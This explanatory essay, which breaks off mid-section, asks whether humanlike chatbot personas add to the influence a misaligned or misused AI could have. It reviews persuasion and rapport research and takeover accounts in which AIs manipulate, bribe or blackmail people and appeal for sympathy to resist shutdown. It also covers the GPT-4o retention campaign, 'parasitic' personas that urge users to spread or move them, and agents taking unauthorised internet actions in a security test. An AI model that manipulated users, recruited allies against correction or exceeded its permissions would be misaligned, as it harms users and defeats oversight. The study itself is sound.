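# Do humanlike AI personas add to the influence a misaligned or misused AI could have?

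## What a humanlike persona is and how influence is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing. Most also have at least some humanlike persona, with features such as a name, a voice, a manner, displays of emotion and sometimes a claim to an inner life. A few companies, such as Replika and Character.AI, sell the persona itself as a companion, but people also look for company in ordinary assistants. In a survey of 2,028 UK adults reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

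Suppose one such model has an aim its users don't know about, such as getting them to move their savings into a particular fund. In one version, the model talks as Maya, who asks how the job interview went and says she has been looking forward to the chat. In the other, the same model with the same aim answers from a bare text box, with no name and no small talk. The difference in how much money the two versions get users to move is a measure of added leverage, which is the influence an AI has with a humanlike persona minus the influence the same AI would have without one. Added leverage could be large, close to zero, or negative if enough people find Maya off-putting.

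### What "humanlike" covers

Surface cues are the most superficial part of a persona. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) lists names, avatars, typing indicators and emojis among the design features that can lead people to attribute human traits to a system. Any such feature is an anthropomorphic cue, and anthropomorphism is the user's act of attributing those traits. A bank's help widget can have all of these features and still be barely sociable.

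Social behaviour includes warmth, curiosity about the user, and small personal disclosures that invite the user to share in return. It is the most likely source of rapport, a sense of closeness and mutual understanding with a conversation partner. Kirk and colleagues use the term relationship-seeking AI for models that show personality and emotion and also act to build a bond. They assess attachment by looking for signs that a user has bonded with the model: sadness when conversations end, feeling understood, reliance and self-disclosure.

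A system can also claim an inner life, for instance by saying that it gets lonely. General-purpose assistants can be friendly while rarely making such claims. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) measured how often four assistants from 2024 showed 14 humanlike behaviours. Relationship-building behaviours, such as empathy and validation, and the use of "I" were the most common in all four. The researchers suspect that developers' training makes assistants friendlier but less likely to mention having a family or a childhood.

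There is no standard way to sort these features. *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025), for example, divides them into perceptive, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive cues. The classification matters less than which feature an experimenter changed. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) made an assistant "warm" by adding emojis and one of three stock greetings that praise the user's question. Maya is very different from that assistant, so a null result for emojis would tell us little about her.

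### Why fluency is hard to separate from the persona

Conversational fluency is the ability to answer relevantly, quickly and at length in natural language, whatever the persona. In practice, fluency is hard to separate from persona because fluent conversation makes people see a person even when nobody has designed one.

Until very recently, only humans could hold an open-ended conversation, so treating apt, responsive language as the sign of a mind was a good rule, and *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people still follow it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call the result linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, and think that knowing one is talking to a machine may not be enough to prevent it. A similar effect has long been called the ELIZA effect, after Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, whose users read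 understanding into very simple replies.

Experiments can reduce an AI's humanlike persona but rarely remove it entirely. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of the same model, one prompted to show many humanlike behaviours and the other to show few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first averaged 4 and the second 3.25, which is still above the midpoint. We can't tell how much of that 3.25 comes from fluency, because the second version kept some humanlike behaviour and the experiment had no less fluent model to compare it with. The remaining humanlike behaviour may also be hard to remove. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) argues that developers design some of this behaviour deliberately, while some probably emerges from training on human text.

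Still, fluency is distinct from seeming human, and at the top end, more fluency seems to make an AI look less human. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) slowed an AI persuader down to human speed, so it sent about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of nearly 300 at once. People then rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale and felt they had learned less from it.

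### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford proposed that computers are social actors, meaning that people automatically apply to computers the social rules they use with each other, even when they know they are dealing with a machine.

Their best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer tutored students on a set of facts, tested them, and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students rated its performance on the same machine and others on an identical machine in another room. People tend to be kinder when someone asks them in person how they did, and the students were likewise kinder when the computer they were rating asked the questions, giving it an average of 5.6 against 4.5 on the other machine. The software referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I".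 In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) reported from an experiment with 48 people that a minimal set of cues was enough to create a computer "personality", and that people responded to it as they would to a similar human personality.

If the strong form of this claim is right, Maya may not matter much, because people already treat the plain text box socially. A larger replication casts doubt on the strong form, however. The original politeness experiment had ten people per group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found the same average, 5.7, in both groups. Heyselaar suggests that the effect occurs only with technology that is still new to people, although participants may also have assumed that the two machines shared data and so been polite to both. *Linguistic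 perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, predicts that the effect will hold for chatbots because they are still new and provide richer social cues. That seems plausible, but the paper predicts it rather than showing it, and being polite in a questionnaire is a much smaller thing than moving one's savings.

### Whose influence, and by what means

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its users and developers did not intend. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more broadly, to include conflict with the intentions of particular communities or of society as a whole.) A misused AI, such as a scammer's romance bot, does what its operator wants, against the interests of the people it talks to. The person in the chat may read the same words in both cases, but a scammer can choose whichever persona works best, whereas a misaligned model may have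 to use the one its developer gave it.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. Other writers use the word only for the rational kind, which is more convenient here. In this sense, persuasion changes minds by giving reasons a person can inspect, while manipulation bypasses or exploits that person's judgment. Maya's fondness for you is not a reason to buy into a fund, so any influence it adds to her pitch looks more like manipulation.

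Both the persona and the plain tool, though, can persuade or manipulate. El-Sayed and colleagues count misrepresenting information as manipulative, and a text box can do that as well as Maya can. They also concede that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise but also uses some body-shaming.

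### Four outcomes

"Influence" can mean any of the following, and studies differ in which they measure:

- Reported trust is what people say about a system when asked. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to behave well.
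- Attitude change is a shift in opinion, usually on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement.
- Reliance is acting on the AI's advice. It becomes overtrust when people rely on a machine more than its performance warrants.
- Consequential action has some cost or effect outside the conversation, like signing a real petition or giving away real money.

Trust and reliance don't always go together. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more but didn't trust it more. Studies also measure reliance in different ways. Kirk and colleagues use users' own reports, while Yazan and colleagues look at whether people reverse a decision they have just made.

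*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 15 versions of a persuasive AI conversation, the effect on support for a petition had essentially no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). In a second study, instructing the AI to supply lots of information on the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. However, all eight strategies raised signing by between 16 and 24 percentage points, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect. Still, most persuasion research measures only attitudes, and a finding that a persona doesn't change opinions is weak evidence that it doesn't change actions.

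### How to read a persuasion experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with expert persuaders followed the usual design. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 0 to 100 scale. The software then randomly assigned them to a conversation, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, and afterwards they rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic.

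Random assignment matters because people who would choose to talk to Maya probably differ from those who would choose the text box. The control group accounts for the drift in scores that occurs even when nobody argues for anything. The effect, or percentage-point shift, is the difference between the persuasion group's average score and the control group's.

Here is an invented example with 300 people per group, all rating the claim that their town should charge for parking.

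| Conversation | Average before | Average after | Shift against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat (control) | 40 | 41 | – |
| Plain text tool | 40 | 49 | 8 points |
| Maya, same model | 40 | 51 | 10 points |

Added leverage is 10 minus 8, or 2 points. The headline "Maya shifts opinion by 10 points" would be true but almost uninformative about the persona, since the text tool alone shifts opinion by 8 points.

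The 2 is an estimate, and another 900 people would give a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. With groups of this size, it might run from −1 to +5. Maya could then be adding nothing or increasing the tool's effect by more than half, so "no significant difference" would be a poor summary. In a real experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found a difference of 0.0 points between their slowed-down AI and championship debaters coached for the task, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6, which does rule out a large gap. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many people, so detecting a small added influence requires many participants.

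Two choices by the experimenter also affect the answer. One is whether to hold the arguments fixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with more fact-checkable claims shifted opinion further, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. If Maya spends half her messages on the job interview, she may make fewer claims and so persuade less. Yazan and colleagues avoided this by giving every version of their assistant the same pre-written arguments, which isolates the effect of tone. Letting the arguments vary gives a closer estimate of the influence a real Maya would have.

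Researchers also have to choose what counts as "without a persona". Kirk and colleagues directly adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from deliberately cold (−1) through the unmodified model (0) to very warm (+1). They estimate that the median model released in 2025 scores about 0.28, already on the warm side. Their main comparisons are between the warm and cold versions, so the differences they measure may well be larger than the difference between a companion app and the assistant most people already use.

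## The case that humanlike personas add leverage

People do things for friends that they wouldn't do for strangers. The worry about Maya is that an AI which seems like a friend can benefit from the same habit. Those who hold this view put it in different ways, but the argument usually comes down to this:

1. A humanlike persona creates rapport, and it makes users think the system means well by them.
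2. People lower their guard with those they like and trust. They tell them more, and they are readier to do what they ask.
3. Both effects occur whatever goal the system has.
4. So if the goal is bad, the persona increases the damage.

The goal can be bad because the AI is misaligned or because somebody is misusing it. The argument applies equally to both cases, which is part of its appeal.

### How a persona builds rapport

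El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, searched the literature in psychology, robotics and computing for features that help an AI system persuade. Several of these features work by building trust and rapport:

- Mirroring means copying the user's emotions or behaviour. People enjoy an interaction more when a system does this, which makes rapport easier to establish.
- Praise should give the user a better opinion of the conversation and of the machine. This can work even when the praise is insincere, at least under some conditions.
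- Expressed shared interests should speed up trust, as they do between people. El-Sayed and colleagues only hypothesise that this carries over to a model that pretends to have interests, and they consider it an open question how far anyone can see an AI as sharing theirs.
- Relational statements describe a bond, such as "you're my best friend". They encourage the user to stop treating the system as a tool for a task and start treating it as a social partner. At the far end, the system flirts or professes to depend on the user emotionally.
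- Simulated empathy, which El-Sayed and colleagues class as a relational statement, should make the user feel an emotional connection with the system.

They also list politeness and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. A chatbot without a persona can be polite and sycophantic, and can to some extent mirror its user's mood, so not everything that builds rapport needs a persona. Relational statements and shared interests do seem to need one, because they require a character who can be the user's friend or like the same bands.

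The psychologist Robert Cialdini linked rapport to compliance, observing that people are more inclined to agree to a request when they think well of the person making it. Rapport can also help with good requests. A user who likes Maya may be more willing to listen to sound reasons for taking up exercise. Partly for this reason, El-Sayed and colleagues place rapport and anthropomorphism in the middle when they rank mechanisms by risk of harm. They rank deception higher, along with strategies such as threats and gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality). But they think rapport with an AI always carries some risk of deception, because warm behaviour suggests feelings that they believe the system can't have.

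### Alignment trust

Liking Maya is different from thinking she is on your side. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, separate two kinds of trust that users can place in an assistant. Competence trust is the belief that the assistant has the skills for the job, and alignment trust is the belief that it, or its developer, has the right motives and commitments towards the user. If Maya recommends a fund, competence trust makes you think she can read the fund's accounts, and alignment trust makes you think she would tell you if they looked bad.

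They describe two ways in which alignment trust can arise. The first is emotional. Users form ties to an assistant that seems friendly and familiar because of its humanlike features and behaviour, and they come to see it as sharing their interests and values. In the second, users infer the assistant's commitments from its role. Someone who asks a medical assistant for advice may expect it to be committed to their health because doctors are. This second way needs very little persona, perhaps only a job title.

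Emotional trust is most likely when users wrongly believe that the assistant can care about them, but Gabriel and colleagues point out that it doesn't require this belief. Some people bond with systems they know to be machines. So a notice saying "you are talking to an AI" would correct a factual mistake but might leave much of the trust in place.

This trust is risky because an AI's friendliness is much weaker evidence of goodwill than a person's. People have to make an effort to stay friendly, and those who befriend others to exploit them tend to get a reputation for it. A developer can make an AI friendly with training or a few lines of instructions, and the same instructions work whatever else the system is doing. Maya would ask about your job interview just as warmly if the fund were a fraud. This is the main reason to believe premise 3.

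Gabriel and colleagues give three ways in which things can go wrong for a user with too much alignment trust:

- The assistant may be accidentally misaligned. Their example is a medical assistant whose developers fine-tuned it on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss medical problems, so that it gives compelling but unsafe advice. (This seems closer to incompetence than to a bad goal, although the user's misplaced trust does the same work in either case.)
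- Users may reveal sensitive information, which malicious outsiders then obtain and use for their own ends.
- The developer's interests may differ from the user's. A user may think of a travel assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit them, when its developer built it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access.

The travel assistant is the most telling of these examples because it involves no malfunction or break-in. Its influence is also hard to detect, because the developer knows what the assistant optimises for but the user doesn't, and each booking may look reasonable.

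What users disclose to a persona can help someone persuade them, as well as putting their privacy at risk. Gabriel and colleagues cite research in which users told companion chatbots things they would normally tell only a close friend, partner or relative. Replies that seem empathetic and non-judgemental can lead users to disclose more. If a user tells Maya about losing a job and quarrelling with the one relative who understands money, whoever is behind Maya learns when to bring up the fund and whom to keep out of the conversation.

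### Seduction, stamina and a confusion with fluency

*The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (Peter, Riemer and West, 2025) is a perspective article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It cites a growing body of research in which recent language models match or outdo many people at writing persuasively and empathetically, work out users' traits from text, and imitate human conversation convincingly. People are usually advised not to attribute human qualities to machines. Peter, Riemer and West expect this advice to fail more and more often because the systems really do behave in humanlike ways, even though they have no true empathy or social understanding. A University of Sydney press release about the article, *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025), explains their term "anthropomorphic seduction"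 as the allure of humanlike qualities in the absence of any true human traits.

In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, a piece for general readers, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) explain how the allure of humanlike chatbots could become influence. Users trust chatbots enough to disclose very personal information. Chatbots are also highly persuasive and have no moral inhibitions, so they could deceive people more effectively than humans do. This combination makes manipulation possible at scale. Peter and colleagues suggest that few things could sell a product better than a trusted companion mentioning it in passing. They want the law to require chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but think this won't be enough, since people can be drawn to a chatbot even when they know it is AI.

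This argument is plausible for AI in general, but it has a gap when applied to personas, because Maya's plain counterpart can also write persuasively, infer traits and reply aptly. Most of what Peter, Riemer and West call anthropomorphic is conversational fluency. If fluent text is already seductive, the name and the small talk may add only a little. Peter, Riemer and West come closest to a claim about the persona itself when they say that ChatGPT's voice mode adds to its seductive appeal and that OpenAI lets users give their version of ChatGPT a personality.

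An earlier analysis, *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), has the same problem, which is easier to see there because much of the argument is a list of reasons an AI might persuade better than a dedicated human. An AI can produce many candidate replies and send the one most likely to work. It has no reputation to protect. It costs little to run, doesn't get tired, and can keep talking to difficult people whom a human persuader would give up on. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see them every few months, while an AI can check in as often as is most effective and adjust its message based on its conversations with every other patient. Finally, an AI can take on a role, such as that of a mental health professional, which may lead people to trust its answers more than they should.

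Only the last of these advantages requires anything like a persona. The others belong equally to the bare text box. However, Burtell and Woodside also list reasons why an AI might persuade less well than a human, and one of them helps the case for personas. People often distrust new technology, and they may find AI systems especially untrustworthy when the systems don't seem human. A persona could then add leverage simply by removing a handicap. (They concede that the effect could go the other way, since some people assume that machines are more trustworthy than humans.)

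Burtell and Woodside argue that the persona matters more in long relationships. Repeated one-to-one conversation builds familiarity that a system can use later, and it allows persuasion in steps too small to notice. They cite Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that began at Microsoft. According to its developers, its conversations averaged 23 turns per session, against nine in text conversations between people. They also imagine a romantic partner chatbot that asks what its user thought of a political debate, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate's competence.

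Their best example of people being less sceptical of a persona they trust comes from advertising law. The US Federal Trade Commission doesn't police "puffery", such as a boast that something is the best product ever, presumably because customers recognise and discount it. They might not discount the same words from a trusted personal assistant. The claim and the evidence for it are identical in both cases, so any difference in sales would come from who seems to be speaking.

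### Why misuse needs no misalignment

This argument doesn't need to predict what goals future AI systems will have, as many arguments about dangerous AI do. Suppose Maya's developer has built her carefully and she follows her instructions exactly. Users come to trust her over a year or two. Then the company changes its business model, a new owner buys it, or a government pressures it, and somebody adds a line to her instructions about an investment fund or a political candidate. The users trusted a character who still has the same name and remembers the same conversations, so whoever writes her instructions inherits that trust without having earned it.

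A human friend is harder to take over in this way. The buyer would have to approach the friend, who might refuse, or accept and feel guilty, or warn you. A con artist also has to befriend victims more or less one at a time, whereas one change to a companion's instructions reaches every user at once. Burtell and Woodside report that Xiaoice had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. They worry that if machines come to hold most persuasive power, people's beliefs could depend heavily on the very small group who run them. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that people couldn't tell current models from humans in short conversations. It raises a similar concern that people who rely on simulated company may give whoever controls it power over their opinions and behaviour.

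Still, a new controller may not be able to use all of the trust, because users know the character well and may notice when it changes. In early 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, discontinued some of its companions' features, and Gabriel and colleagues quote a user who objected that Replikas were not "trivial fungible goods". A takeover would probably work best if the controller changed almost nothing about the character and asked users for little at first. This limits how quickly anyone could exploit the trust, but it also makes the attempt harder to spot.

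### Which premises are empirical

Premise 1 is a psychological claim, and it could be false of openly artificial systems. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants thought it was human. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) gives some support to the part of the premise about perceived good intentions. It found that users who saw an assistant as more personlike also tended to think it had their interests in mind. This is a correlation, so perhaps people who already trust an assistant are quicker to see it as personlike.

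Premise 2 is empirical too, and it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. People might disclose more to Maya without obeying her more, or feel safer with her and still check the fund's fees. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, report that humanlike design in a financial decision-support system increased people's trust, which lowered the risk they perceived. This is evidence that humanlike design makes people less wary, but not that it makes them more likely to do what the system recommends.

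Premise 3 is mostly conceptual. Rapport depends on the behaviour a user sees, which by definition excludes a hidden goal. But the premise is also partly empirical, because goals tend to show up in behaviour eventually. If Maya mentioned the fund every evening, she would soon seem less like a friend and more like a salesman, so a system trying to keep its influence would have to use it sparingly.

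The conclusion also depends on a comparison with the text box, which none of the premises makes. Someone could accept that people like and trust Maya and do as she asks, and still think they would have done the same for the text box. Most of the disagreement between the two views is about this comparison.

### Requests that argument can't win

The persona seems to add the most influence when there is no good argument for what the system wants. If the fund has low fees and a strong record, Maya and the text box can both say so, and their influence will come mostly from those facts. But there is little argument to offer when the request is to keep a conversation secret from one's sister, pay for a subscription because Maya gets lonely, or help her with something she can't explain yet. People who agree to requests like these usually do it for someone's sake, which gives Maya an advantage over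 a text box with no persona.

Gabriel and colleagues describe how users who take a companion chatbot's expressed feelings as genuine can come to feel responsible for its well-being. These users feel guilty when they fail to meet its supposed needs, and may give up time and resources to meet them. They may also feel that they ought to endorse the views of a companion they love, or hand decisions over to it entirely. A system that expresses no needs has no obvious way to produce these effects.

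If the claim is true in this form, personas should matter little in a fifteen-minute debate about parking charges, more when the system asks for a favour, and most when the favour requires a sacrifice and the relationship is long. This is hard to test because ethics boards won't readily let researchers build up someone's affection for a year and then exploit it. A sceptic could fairly object that proponents have narrowed the claim to the cases with the least evidence.

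Besides arguing honestly, the text box can lie about the fund or, with access to money, pay people to help. But lies and payment may not secure help that continues once it requires sacrifice or the truth comes out. People who discover that an AI has tricked them have good reason to stop helping it, and hired help may leave for a better offer or report the job to the police. Somebody who is attached to Maya might help her even after learning that she is working against her own developers.

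## Human allies in accounts of how an AI could gain power

Human help would be valuable to an AI whose developers wanted to stop it. The AI runs on someone else's machines and can't legally hold property, and anyone with the right access can switch it off. A human helper could open a bank account for it, rent servers, assure worried colleagues that it is safe, or campaign against its shutdown.

An AI could do some of these jobs with little human help. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky observes that people can usually rent server time without showing up in person, so an AI could pose as a customer. But he thinks human allies would still be useful as cover. If they officially owned the property and servers, the authorities could find it very hard to notice the danger and respond.

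The jobs also require different amounts of loyalty. Someone who rents out a server doesn't need to know who the customer is. An engineer who keeps vouching for a system after warning signs have appeared needs a stronger motive, such as greed, fear, conviction or affection. Of these, a humanlike persona most obviously helps produce affection, so it matters how much takeover stories rely on affection.

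### Recruits in four takeover accounts

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the later debate. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide, summarises the book's chapter on how an AI might take control. Karnofsky argues in an essay that AIs could defeat humanity even without being much cleverer than people. Joe Carlsmith's long report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the danger into steps. AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), is a fictional month-by-month forecast.

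| Account | How the AI gets human help | What a humanlike persona contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Social manipulation | Nothing specific |
| Karnofsky | Manipulation, deception, threats, promises, and ways to make money | Nothing |
| Carlsmith | Payment, promises, persuasion (including deception and moral appeals), coercion | Nothing directly, though a moral appeal could draw on one |
| AI 2027 | Good advice, lobbying, traded favours, high wages, perhaps blackmail; officials also become attached | Charm and avatars make officials more dependent |

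Social manipulation is one of six "superpowers" in Bostrom's chapter, alongside abilities such as hacking and technology research. The AI would use it to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wants. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Such an AI could behave like Maya with one person and like a tax lawyer with the next, so taking away the persona its developer gave it would barely reduce its influence.

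Karnofsky's account relies on the number of AIs rather than on superpowers. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. If the copies turned against humanity, they would try to set up a headquarters safe from shutdown. They could offer human allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, then ask them to buy property and rent servers. They could threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. They could also tell people, sincerely, that AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better.

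That promise appeals to self-interest, and an AI without a humanlike persona could make it. But the recruit has to believe that the AI will keep its word once it no longer needs them, which is a version of the alignment trust that Gabriel and colleagues describe. Karnofsky doesn't discuss why anyone would believe this. A year of friendly conversation might help convince the recruit, but so might a record of paying on time.

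Carlsmith lists similar ways to obtain human labour, but in his account an AI first gets into a powerful position without recruiting anyone. He imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans, which will design vaccines or election strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimps don't care about people and would seize power if it got them more food. People would still keep giving them more influence, whether or not they liked the chimps, because those who refused would lose their elections and fall behind their competitors.

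Of these accounts, only AI 2027 gives an AI's persona a large role. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds increasingly capable AIs. By July 2027, 10% of Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI a close friend. In December, senior officials can talk by video to charismatic avatars of Agent-5, a misaligned system that is a more engaging conversation partner than any human. Most of them talk to it for hours a day. Within a few months, losing it would feel like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. Even people who are suspicious of Agent-5 often become less so after long conversations with it.

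The most important decisions come before the avatars, though. In October, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-5's predecessor despite signs that it is misaligned, largely because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In November, OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy, again with China in mind. Later, high pay attracts workers to Agent-5's factories, and alarming claims about Chinese weapons persuade the generals.

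Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist. Lobbyists depend heavily on charm and personal contacts, so this doesn't concede that the persona is unnecessary. A better test would be an Agent-5 with the same arguments and no personality. In the story, humans could still have shut Agent-5 down in December 2027, probably the last month in which they could plausibly have kept control. Officials might have found it easier to shut down a brilliant but dull adviser than a friend. They might equally have refused to give up even a dull adviser because it was the best employee they had ever had.

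These accounts are arguments and stories, so they can't show what would lead people to help an AI. They don't discuss personas, but that is only weak evidence that personas don't matter. The first three appeared before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when few people had held a long conversation with a capable AI. Those three are also mostly about whether an AI could gain power, rather than which features of its manner would help.

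### The route through sympathy

People who would turn down a bribe might still openly defend an AI that they thought could suffer, because they would think it was the right thing to do. Carlsmith points out that an AI that wants people to deploy it has an incentive to appeal to their ethical concern about how they treat it. He expects this concern to be justified in some cases, but the incentive exists either way.

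In a small example from AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team tests one of its models by pretending that an AI rights activist has got into the compound and is offering to move the model to an unmonitored computer. The team wants to know whether the model will accept, but the test also depends on such an activist being believable.

This route depends on a persona more than payment or threats do. A system that says it is frightened of deletion gives people a reason to protect it, and one that never mentions feelings gives them much less. (Some philosophers might still defend the quiet system, on the basis of how it works.)

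Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the best-known warning about this in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He feared that many people would campaign for AI rights, and even AI citizenship, if developers built "seemingly conscious AI", which imitates consciousness so well that people can't distinguish its claims about itself from a person's. He saw no evidence that existing models were conscious, but thought developers could build a seemingly conscious one within two or three years, mostly with existing techniques, by combining features such as long memory, an empathetic personality and claims to subjective experience.

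Suleyman's argument doesn't require the AI to want anything. He is concerned about how the illusion of consciousness would affect users and society, so his essay supports only part of a takeover story. The campaigners for AI rights would also have to become strong enough to block a shutdown, and the AI they protected would have to be dangerous. The campaigners might also be right that AIs deserve rights. Karnofsky accepts that possibility and would welcome a compromise that respected those rights, but he worries that AIs able to defeat humanity would have no need to compromise.

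### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users have already mounted something like a campaign against a shutdown. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many users found unusually warm. Users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Supporters protested again, under the name Keep4o, but OpenAI retired the model as planned on February 13.

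Users who were attached to GPT-4o helped to keep it in service for another six months. This is the clearest real case of people opposing an AI's withdrawal partly because of its personality, but we can learn little from it about what such people could do for a dangerous AI. OpenAI had commercial reasons to give way to paying customers, and it kept full control of the model throughout. Some protesters weren't grieving, but preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it. The campaign failed once the number of users had fallen far enough.

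There is also no good evidence that GPT-4o wanted or organised the protests. Ordinary product decisions could have produced users' loyalty without any such intent. According to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post partly drafted with AI, users who tested an excessively sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 came back more often. A company that keeps the versions people return to will tend to end up with models that people miss.

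The same post goes much further and describes GPT-4o as creating a mystical religion to propagate itself through human hosts. The post bases this on the work of Adele Lopez, who is more careful about what the model intended.

### Lopez's "parasitic" personas

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Lopez described chatbots that had taken on similar mystical characters, often preoccupied with spirals, in conversations with many users. She traced almost all of them to ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o. The relationship between user and character often became romantic, and the next most common descriptions of it were "friend" and "brother".

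From about June 2025, the characters began to direct projects. Lopez found this pattern very consistent, and thought most of the users were not the sort of people to start such projects themselves. In some projects, users wrote and shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out the same character in other people's chatbots. In others, they campaigned for AI rights, which Lopez was most comfortable with because it was mostly open and honest. Users also moved their characters to other companies' models, often at the AI's suggestion. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, based on a search of at least hundreds of Reddit accounts, also describes people who post on behalf of AIs.

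These users did unpaid work for a chatbot character to which many of them felt close, which is roughly what the case for personas predicts. The evidence is thin in several ways, though:

- Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was somewhere between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. She said that she wasn't very organised about collecting the data.
- She found people because they posted, so the sample leaves out anyone who enjoyed a similar relationship quietly and did nothing for it.
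- There was no comparison group. Perhaps the character drew people into projects, or perhaps people who were already looking for a mission encouraged the character.
- The work consisted largely of writing and posting, which costs much less than handing over one's savings or breaking the law.

In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, one reader suggested that the users might see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings, and that "misguided altruism" would be a better description than parasitism. Lopez replied that many were also acting out of an inflated self-importance, which the AI had planted and reinforced. A commenter who had been through a months-long episode of this kind reported grandiose delusions and increased suggestibility. If Lopez is right, flattery matters as well as affection for the character, and El-Sayed and colleagues' list suggests that a chatbot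 needs very little persona to flatter someone.

It is less clear whether the characters intended any of this. Lopez was increasingly convinced that words like "trying" and "hopes" apply to them, but thought there was still room for doubt. Several commenters preferred an explanation based on selection. If chatbots produce many characters by chance and a few urge their users to post about them, those few will spread, because other people will copy the posts into their own chatbots and future models may train on them. The rest will disappear when their conversations end. Characters could spread this way without planning to, much as a cold virus does. Another commenter held users mainly responsible, and compared the model to a mirror that enlarges ideas they already have.

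The selection account is enough to explain the seeds, so the cases don't show that GPT-4o had a goal of its own, let alone a goal of gaining power. They do show that a character can recruit helpers without such a goal. This is slightly reassuring about GPT-4o but less so about later systems, because a model that did have a goal could learn how to recruit helpers from the same posts.

A seed also transfers less than it may seem to. It is text that someone can paste into another company's model to make that model imitate the character. Any hidden goals the original model had stay in its weights, the numbers set by training, unless they are somehow part of the character too. The imitation is also unreliable. The commenter who had the episode could recreate the character in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but models that reason at length before answering dropped it. A devoted user who wanted to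 rescue a misaligned AI would have to get the weights, which would take a hacker or an employee.

### Pressure without a bond

In July 2026, a model tried to get a stranger's help by a quite different method, according to the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The institute had run a difficult cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

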